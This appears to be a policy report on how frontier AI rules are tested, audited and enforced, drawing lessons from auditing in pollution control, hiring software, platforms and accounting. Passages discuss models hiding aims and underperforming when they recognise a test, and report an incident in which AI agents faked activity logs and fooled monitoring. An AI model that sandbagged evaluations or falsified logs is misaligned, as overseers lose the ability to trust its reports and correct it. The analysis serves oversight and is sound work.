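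The provider sets that threshold under the Code. The provider must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and add an "appropriate" safety margin. The Code doesn't expressly prohibit a provider from moving a threshold after seeing a model's scores, but the provider would have to record the change and the reasons for it in a changelog that goes to the AI Office.

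Testers also need a proxy for the harm, because they can't let someone release a pathogen to find out whether the model helped. The Code's examples range from sets of questions to "human uplift" studies, which typically compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Question sets are easy to run, but a model could score well and be little help in a laboratory, or score badly and still help someone who knows what to ask. OpenAI's dispute over autonomy showed how much can depend on such a proxy.

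Time is the easiest part of an evaluation to cut. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, while SB 53 sets no minimum. Testers use the time to adapt their methods, rerun tests and find bugs. A bug that stops a model halfway through a task usually looks like a lack of ability.

Most of these shortcuts make a model look less capable. Giving it fewer attempts, shortening the test and testing a version that refuses requests all tend to lower its score. A company would therefore tend to find its models safer than they are, even if it only wanted to save time and money.

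### Models that stay inside the company

A company may use a model for months before it has to give anyone a full evaluation. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites a finding by the research group METR that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

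The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, which seems to exclude a model that only the provider's staff can use. Pistillo's best argument for including such models relies on a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's binding articles. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" can include supplying a system for one's own use. An AI agent that writes and runs code for the provider's engineers would seem to qualify, at least if some of those engineers work in the EU.

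However, the same recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) relies on the first part of the recital without mentioning this exemption, which makes the EU's coverage look firmer than it is. The paper does support its case by reporting that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code. Such a company would have some difficulty arguing that the model writing the code wasn't essential to its products.

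Even if models used only internally were covered, the Code ties the detailed Model Report to market release. Before then, providers can rely on "lighter-touch" evaluations that need not meet the Code's standards for rigour. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for these models, the AI Office would mainly see the provider's general safety framework.

They find three gaps across the EU rules, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. It is often unclear when internal use triggers a duty. The rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between assessments, although a company can retrain an internal model daily and keep connecting it to new tools. If the company judges each change immaterial, it may never have to reassess the model, even if the changes add up to a large one. Finally, officials can't easily ask about a model they don't know exists. New York's register of developers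 will help them identify companies, but not the models those companies use internally. Outsiders learned about the unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face hack because of the attack itself.

California is unusual in requiring regular information about internal use. SB 53's duty to send summaries to Cal OES covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, extensive or not. Kwon and Casper worry that the law doesn't define "extensively", but this matters less than they suggest, because the word appears in a different clause, on how a framework deals with decisions to use a model.

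The summaries can also reach Cal OES after a model's release. Even on the default three-month schedule, a company could start using a model internally in early January, release it in early March and first mention the internal use to Cal OES at the end of March. The summaries don't have to include the underlying test data either. Cal OES's public page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statute and links to a confidential portal, but doesn't explain what a good summary would contain.

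### Can testing show that a model has no hidden aims?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides an aim throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it. Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability, but even a generous, well-designed test can't prove in the same way that a hidden aim is absent.

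A clean result is still useful evidence if the test would often catch a model with a hidden aim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches half of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If it catches one in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%. But nobody knows the catch rate for a model that is good at recognising tests.

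Seth and Sankarapu go further and argue that governments now demand proof that testing can't supply. For each of 21 laws, codes and other documents, they judged how much access to a model its evidence would require, on a five-step scale that starts with querying the model. They compared this with the access that independent evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rated a document green if evaluators had enough access, amber if secure arrangements could close the gap, and red if the necessary access wasn't in use at scale. None was green for all its claims. Singapore's AI Verify, which tests narrower properties such as bias, came closest. The EU's duties for the most advanced models were amber, and SB 53 was red.

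The coding is the weakest part of the paper. Its table gives SB 53 and the EU duties the same level of access but different colours. SB 53 is red because Seth and Sankarapu read it as requiring developers to establish that a model has no hidden objectives, but the law requires them to describe and summarise their own assessments. They also wrongly say that SB 53 has no civil penalties. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original texts and acknowledge that the coding partly reflects their view of what evaluators should be able to obtain.

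The paper tested whether its result held under different codings. It recoded five disputed documents as green for simpler claims but still counted claims about hidden objectives as failures. Since a document had to pass on every claim to count as green, this test could hardly have changed the result.

The Code directs providers to "minimise" the risk that a model deceives its testers and to allow for what the tests may have missed, but it doesn't require proof either. The logical point is still a good reason to distrust any company that treats a passed test as proof of safety.

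Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside models as well. They cite a study in which a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They accept that such methods are immature, and most outside evaluators don't have the access to use them. But the Code already lists a model's internal activations among the things evaluators should receive "as appropriate". The AI Office could press for this kind of testing through its interpretation of "appropriate", without waiting for a new law.

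### Clean on test days

A deceptive AI model might cheat on a safety test in roughly the way Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests. The cars' software detected the official test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It then turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, put the number of affected cars in the United States at nearly half a million.

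The cars passed the official test, so it couldn't reveal the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesels on the road and in the laboratory, with puzzling results. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits this work with prompting the official investigation. In September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

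People can also change their behavior during a test without secret software. Some American air monitors run only one day in six, on a predictable schedule. Zou (2021) used satellite data in *Unwatched Pollution* and found that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. Polluters seemed to cut back briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of violating the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. According to the American Economic Association, the places with the largest gaps between monitored and unmonitored days tended to have wood-products and mining industries.

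Volkswagen's software was illegal, and regulators could trace it to one company. The satellite data Zou used showed a pattern but not who was responsible, and many of the actions behind it may have been lawful. For example, a factory can choose which day to run its dirtiest process, and an air-quality warning serves the public whenever it is issued.

Frontier AI could have both problems. A model might learn to recognise a test and underperform on it, even though no engineer told it to. The Code's definition of deception includes this behaviour. A company might also time its assessments conveniently, for example by evaluating an internal model just before giving it powerful new tools. Continuous monitoring would make such timing harder.

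Road tests and satellites worked because the polluters didn't control the measurements. The Code provides for similar outside testing of released models. Unless a model is at least about as safe as a reference model, its provider must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Outsiders have no equivalent way to test a model that never leaves the company.

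## What happens when outside auditors check compliance?

Auditors given access by a developer can see things that regulators and independent researchers usually can't, such as raw test logs, warnings from safety staff and models the company never releases. How much anyone else learns from an audit depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor examines and who sees the results. In pollution control, hiring software and social media, lawmakers have mostly let the audited company choose and pay the auditor, and have often given it a large say in what the audit covers and who sees the results.

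### Auditing the paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* that audits tend to drift from what an organisation does to how it documents its own controls. Auditors can't watch everything a company does and may lack the expertise to judge it, but they can examine the system by which the company supervises itself, including its policies, sign-offs and committee minutes. Power called this the "control of control".

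Managers at the company then learn which records auditors ask for and produce more of them. Staff spend less time on useful work that leaves no record, such as following up a hunch that a test result is wrong. Eventually an auditor can honestly certify that a control system works as described, even though nobody has checked whether it makes the product safer.

This could easily happen in frontier AI. If a developer's safety framework promises that a committee will review every test for biological-weapons risk before a release, an auditor could confirm within a day that the committee met and approved the test, and the company could truthfully say it had been audited. Finding out whether the test was any good could take weeks, because the auditor would need access to the model, computing power and people who understand both biology and AI.

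Checking documents still has some value, because minutes showing that the committee had never met would reveal a broken promise, which SB 53 treats as a violation. Power's claim was also broader than his evidence. In *The audit society – second thoughts* (2000), he accepted that many of his arguments needed more empirical support, and that researchers had yet to show that the "audit explosion" he described extended beyond the UK.

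### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Auditors who are supposed to measure conduct directly may still not report it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether better incentives would change that, working with the same regulator as in their experiment on extra inspections.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent the regulator an annual report. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit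 of a textile plant, by far the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

The sample consisted of all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- a random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use;
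- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings ("back-checks");
- in the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

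Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges back-check some plants under the usual system. This let them compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' findings at the same plants at about the same time. The table gives the results for suspended particles, an air pollutant.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random draw |
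| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | Central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Auditors' readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as above the limit for particles, whereas the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors seem to have favoured figures just under the limit because these made a plant appear legal but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't simply come from hiring more honest auditors.

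Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

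Honest audits led to some cuts in pollution, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

### Which change worked?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the back-checks, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few plants to test each one alone. Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution under the reformed system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that accuracy pay had a separate effect. But the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so another change at the start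 of the second year could explain part of the jump.

The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the usual system, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too. Even a fairly low rate of checking can expose an auditor who cheats often. If an auditor invented readings at ten plants and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one check would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

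The changes probably also depended on each other. Without random assignment, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor. An auditor who expected no back-checks could collect the fixed fee and still take a bribe. A legislature that adopted only the cheapest part of the reform would have little reason to expect the same results.

The nearest equivalent to a back-check in frontier AI would be for a second team to repeat a random sample of a developer's safety tests. That team would need the same version of the model, which the developer might have changed by then. Randomly assigning auditors to developers would be harder to copy, because few organisations can test a frontier model well, and some of those already work for the developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year.

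Gujarat's regulator also had a record of imposing penalties. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. But it gave the audit reports only a cursory review because it didn't believe them, and industry had gone to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up. More accurate reports gave the regulator information it could use, but they would be less useful to an authority that rarely penalises anyone.

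### Hiring software in New York City

Roughly 30% of the Gujarat plants submitted no audit in a given year, under either system, even though the regulator could close them for failing to do so. New York City has had much more trouble determining which employers must have an audit. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them independently audited every year and to post a summary of the results online. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours applicants of each sex and racial group.

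For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders couldn't tell whether such employers were exempt or in violation, a problem the researchers called "null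 compliance". The sample also leaned towards employers of Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices sent only to applicants.

The published audits showed better results than auditors described for the market as a whole. Federal agencies often use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that level, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, failed the test. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

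Publishing audits was supposed to put pressure on employers with biased tools, but those employers may also have the strongest financial reason to hide the results. The law doesn't require a tool to pass, but a published failure could become evidence in a discrimination case. The fine for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a large discrimination case could cost much more.

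Incomplete data can also make a tool look fairer in an audit than it is. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which just meets the 80% rule. If it also rejected 20 women who hadn't stated their sex, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, or a third, and the ratio would fall to 67%. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find and concluded that missing data could often hide violations of this kind. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers or auditors replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address, so the researchers had to save copies themselves.

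Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also don't specify how an auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Access is a particular problem because most employers lease their tools, so neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software and training data.

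The city department that enforces the law didn't make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

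The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

### Social media in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a harder job than calculating selection rates. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to children or to elections, and to pay for an independent audit every year. Each company chooses its auditor, sends the audit report to the authorities and publishes a version of it.

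An auditor has to decide what counts as an adequate response to a risk. One firm might require evidence that a platform had reduced children's exposure to harmful videos, while another might accept proof that the platform had considered the problem and adopted a policy. The European Commission's final rules for the audits steered auditors towards the second approach. The rules base the audit criteria on the benchmarks that a platform's own managers use to judge compliance, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*. Many audit firms and platforms had asked the Commission during the consultation to remove any suggestion that auditors could or should substitute their own criteria, and it did.

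The audit firms had a reasonable case for not inventing a legal standard. That work belongs to regulators and courts, and an auditor who did it could be blamed if a court later disagreed. But when auditors judge each platform against its own benchmarks, a platform with undemanding benchmarks can get a good audit more easily than one with ambitious benchmarks.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* They drew heavily on methods used to audit companies' finances and their environmental and social reports. Financial auditors work with detailed accounting standards, but no comparable standards existed for the first round of platform audits. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, found that the value of an audit therefore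 depended on which firm did it and how that firm defined the key terms.

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) reviewed most of the first reports and found many unambitious. Auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or meaningfully assess systemic risks, especially those from the recommender systems that choose what users see. Some reports left gaps that Holznagel considered illegitimate. But the reports usefully disclosed some of the platforms' benchmarks, so a regulator can now challenge any it considers too weak.

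In the second round, auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Platforms also continued to have trouble with their terms and conditions, their systems for reporting illegal content and their transparency reports. The law is fairly specific about what many of these must contain, so an auditor can check a document or procedure against a list. Regulators were concentrating on systemic risk, where auditors had the least to check against. This fits Power's argument, though the platforms may also have performed worst on the duties where auditors found the most fault.

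X has changed its auditor since the first round. A company can have good reasons to switch, such as price or expertise. But if it can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes, the auditor has to consider whether reporting an unwelcome finding could mean losing next year's contract.

### What frontier AI rules require

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before they passed the bill. A developer can therefore decide whether to have an outside check. If it does, it chooses and pays the evaluators, agrees with them what to examine, and writes the summary that the public reads.

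Illinois will require a yearly audit from 1 January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's usual system. The auditor will presumably spend much of the audit comparing the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, because the state sets no technical standard for how safe a model must be. The auditor may then face the same problem as the platforms' auditors in Europe. It can easily check a promise to run a particular test before each release, but to check a promise to keep risk "acceptable", it must either accept the company's definition or supply another.

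Illinois's outside audits could still be a real improvement on California's approach. A competent auditor would notice if a company had skipped a promised test, which the Attorney General might otherwise learn only from a whistleblower. Illinois also avoids the worst problem with New York City's law. It identifies large developers by computing power and revenue, so a company can't escape the rules by saying that its managers don't rely much on the model. The state would gain most if it read the auditors' full findings, including any disagreements with the company, and followed up on them.

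Losing a client could hurt an auditor more in frontier AI than in Gujarat, where each audit team could take on up to 15 plants. A small firm that specialises in frontier models might have three clients, and would lose a third of its income if one left. A big accounting firm could afford the loss more easily, but it would probably have to hire technical experts, and it might also hope to sell the developer other services.

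The White House Accord has the earliest deadline, with its six signatories due to have hired outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The audits are meant to cover internal controls, but the minimum standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so auditors could start work a month before they have standards to check against. If the standards mainly require committees, policies and sign-offs, the auditors could meet the Accord's terms without testing a model.

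The other deadlines announced for the Accord concern safety teams, control standards and board reviews, not publication of the auditors' findings. Confidentiality might encourage companies to be frank with their auditors, and publishing some security findings would help attackers. But if only the company and the administration see the results, outsiders can't tell whether an auditor found nothing wrong or found problems that the company ignored. Investors would presumably welcome news that a company had passed its audit, so companies have a reason to announce good results and keep quiet about bad ones, much as some New York employers appear to have done.

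### Eighteen days at OpenAI

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows how much the terms of access can determine what outsiders find. It wasn't a compliance audit, and no frontier AI law required it. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of its models' activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its safeguards and its response to the incident from the inquiry.

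Within those limits, the investigators examined what the AI agents did rather than how OpenAI described its controls. Power thought auditors were giving up this kind of direct examination of conduct. A reviewer who only checked that OpenAI kept activity logs could have missed that agents had faked parts of them. OpenAI also deserves some credit for granting access, since it could have refused and the findings were embarrassing.

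The investigators examined only events from 26 June onwards, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. They therefore couldn't establish whether the models had been faking logs for weeks or had only just started. If the faking had started earlier, OpenAI might have had a chance to catch the problem before its models attacked another company.

Leaving out the safeguards and the response had a larger effect, because regulators most need to know about those. California's lawsuit, for example, is partly about whether the safeguards were adequate. The faked logs suggest that some of the monitoring was easy to fool, but the investigators couldn't judge whether OpenAI should have expected this or whether it acted quickly enough once warned.

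The investigators may have had to accept these terms to get any access, and their findings were useful. Readers also know what the inquiry left out, so they have no reason to think it approved the safeguards. An auditor hired under the White House Accord could accept equally narrow terms. If the company then announced a clean audit without publishing the terms, outsiders couldn't tell which safeguards had passed and which the auditor had never examined.

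## Which design features have narrowed the gap?

Other industries have tried many ways of bringing practice closer to the rules, and the evidence on them is very uneven. Researchers have assigned inspections at random, as in Gujarat, so they can be fairly sure that the inspections caused any change. For most other features, they have had to compare companies that may have differed in other ways, or study a single programme without a comparison group.

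### Random inspections

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which makes their effect hard to measure. A factory that has had a bad year for accidents may be inspected and then improve simply because the next year is more typical. California's workplace safety regulator happened to avoid this problem by randomly selecting some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the selected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

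Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings. They counted compensation claims instead of relying on employers' injury logs, so an employer couldn't have improved its result by leaving injuries out of a log.

A larger trial covered a federal programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The same three researchers reported in 2023 that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of 9%. Random selection allowed them to measure the benefit of inspections, but they estimated that the agency could have prevented about twice as many injuries with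 the same number of inspections if it had chosen the workplaces better.

Extra random visits achieved much less in Gujarat than in California. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, whereas a Californian inspector who sees an unguarded saw can fine the employer and order a repair even if nobody has been hurt. This suggests that random inspection works when inspectors can recognise ordinary violations and act on them.

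### Inspecting the auditors

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. These companies still choose and pay their auditors, but an auditor who is lenient with a client now risks having the board's staff select that audit and review the working papers. The board inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years, and by law it must publish a report on each inspection.

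Inspections began across the United States at about the same time, so researchers couldn't easily compare inspected American firms with uninspected ones. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) instead compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These auditors are also subject to inspection by the board, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to report serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and to warn that a client might go out of business. Their clients also appeared to manipulate their earnings less.

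Going-concern opinions, in which auditors warn that a company may go out of business, are a doubtful sign of audit quality. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, used the board's inspection data and found that audits with these opinions had more deficiencies, perhaps because some auditors use the warning as a disclaimer. Several other common measures did predict which audits the inspectors would fault. Lamoreaux's result therefore still has support, though countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways that affected their auditors.

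Auditors can also try to find out which audits the board will inspect. If they can prepare for an inspection, its results are a poor guide to the quality of their uninspected audits. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees who obtained confidential lists of its audits due for inspection, and staff at the firm revised some of the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

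The inspectors themselves depend on political support. During Trump's second term, the SEC, which oversees the board, has replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. In August 2026 the board published unusually good results for the four biggest accounting firms. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 20% in 2024, but only 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%.

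CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains the latest fall in the overall deficiency rate at 1 in 14,000. Earlier trends would have led to a rate of about 14% or 17%. It suggests that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed some of the staff's findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. Outsiders can't tell from a falling deficiency rate whether audits have improved or inspections have become more lenient. The law requires the board to publish its results, but keeps secret the draft reports that might settle the question.

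### Inspectors who stay on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors permanently at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. Unlike visiting inspectors, who see a company for a few days, they can watch routine work, attend meetings and notice when a repair is repeatedly delayed. The commission limits how long they can serve at one site so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

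Resident inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Plant records had described rusty deposits on the lid two years earlier, but the resident inspectors hadn't followed them up. The commission's headquarters had also let the plant run several weeks past its deadline for a special inspection. The commission's inspector general concluded that officials did this largely to limit the cost to the owner. Those officials worked in Maryland, so living near the plant didn't cause their decision.

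The statistical evidence is better for banks. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) used records of how American bank supervisors spent their time. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district got more attention than banks of the same size that weren't among the largest in their own districts. The banks that got more attention made less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is evidence for close supervision in general, since the study didn't isolate the effect of on-site examiners.

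Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) compared how federal and state examiners treated the same American banks. They could do this because many state-chartered banks alternate between the two on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. The researchers found no support for the common suspicion that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

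If that is right, rotating individual inspectors won't remove every source of leniency. An agency that worries about harming an important local employer or a national industry will pass that worry on to each new inspector. Alternating between two agencies with different loyalties could help more, although it costs more and lets a company play one against the other.

Even a large team of on-site inspectors can miss what matters. Dozens of examiners were working in JPMorgan Chase's offices in 2012 when a group of the bank's London traders lost about $6 billion. Senate investigators found that the bank had left the portfolio out of some reports to its supervisor, and that the supervisor hadn't pressed for the missing information.

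### Meters and automatic fines

The American acid rain programme took much of the discretion out of enforcement. From 1995 it required power plants to hold a tradable allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Meters in their chimneys recorded emissions continuously, and a plant that emitted more than its allowances covered had to pay $2,000 for each extra ton.

*The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) reports that Congress wrote the penalty into the law and set it well above the expected cost of complying. The penalty was also automatic, so no official had to decide whether a violation was serious enough to pursue. The agricultural economics magazine *Choices* (2005) puts the fine at more than ten times the cost of cutting another ton of SO2.

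For example, suppose an allowance cost $150 and a plant was 1,000 tons over its limit. The plant could buy the missing allowances for $150,000 or pay a $2 million fine. If the regulator had caught only one violation in 20, the expected fine would have been $100,000, and cheating would have been cheaper than buying allowances. With a working meter, the chance of detection was close to 100%, so the expected fine was nearly $2 million and buying allowances was cheaper.

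Burtraw (1996) reports that plants emitted 40% less than the programme allowed in its first year, and that virtually all of them complied without any enforcement action. Power plant emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, although the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. Schmalensee and Stavins also credit the fine and the meters with compliance of nearly 100% in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012).

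However, complying was unexpectedly cheap. Railway deregulation had cut the price of bringing low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana, so many plants could reduce emissions by switching to it. Nobody ran the same programme without meters or automatic fines, so it's impossible to say how much of the near-perfect compliance came from those features and how much from cheap coal and the freedom to trade. One participant at a 2011 workshop that Chan and colleagues describe had opposed the meters because of their cost, but later came to see them as central to the programme's legitimacy.

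Meters worked less well in China, which set strict new limits for power plants in 2014. In the populous regions with the toughest limits, plants reported large reductions in sulphur dioxide that satellites didn't detect, according to MIT Energy Initiative's *Tracking emissions in China*. Some companies may have falsified their readings, perhaps because they couldn't meet the limits in time. Satellites also pick up pollution from other nearby sources, so the mismatch doesn't prove fraud at any particular plant. But a company's own meters need an independent check, most of all when the limit is hard to meet.

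Automatic fines also need a measure of harm that everyone accepts as fair. A ton of sulphur dioxide is much the same whichever plant emits it. Most frontier AI risks have no such unit, though a law could impose automatic fines for something simpler, such as a late report.

### Hammers for late regulators

Regulators can also fail to comply. In 1976, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules for hazardous waste within 18 months. The agency missed the deadline and issued its first main rules in 1980, after a lawsuit. It then delayed further rules under the Reagan administration (Hill 1991, *An Overview of RCRA*). Congress responded in 1984 with "hammers", strict requirements that take effect automatically if the agency doesn't issue its own rule in time.

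The main hammer concerned the burial of hazardous waste. The EPA had to decide how companies must treat each type of waste before burying it. If it hadn't set a standard for a waste on its schedule by 8 May 1990, nobody could bury that waste, with narrow exceptions. Companies usually benefit when a rule that will bind them is delayed, but this delay would have stopped them from burying their waste, so they had a strong reason to want the agency to finish.

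The same law included a softer version, the "soft hammer", for the first two-thirds of the schedule, due in 1988 and 1989. If the EPA missed those dates, companies could keep using landfills and ponds that met certain technical standards, as long as they certified that no practical treatment was available. This weaker threat put less pressure on the agency to be on time. The agency missed the first date for some wastes, and EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988) set out how the soft hammer would apply to them.

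Congress gave the EPA six months to set a treatment standard for any waste it classed as hazardous after 1984, but didn't impose an automatic ban if the agency missed the deadline. The agency missed those deadlines, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. The agency then agreed to a court-approved schedule and issued the outstanding rules in stages between 1991 and 1998. For the older wastes, which did face an automatic ban, it finished the last set of standards on the day the ban was due to take effect.

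This comparison is unusually good because the agency, the law and the type of rule were the same. But the EPA had more than five years to deal with the older wastes and only six months for each new one, so it might have missed the deadlines for new wastes even if they had carried a hammer.

Federal agencies met fewer than half of the deadlines Congress set between 1995 and 2014, but nearly 80% of those set by courts, according to R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines*. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, likewise found that agencies had met or would probably meet about half of 87 early deadlines in a 1986 law on cleaning up toxic sites. Agencies may meet court deadlines more often partly because judges hear what an agency can manage before setting a date, and can hold officials who ignore them in contempt.

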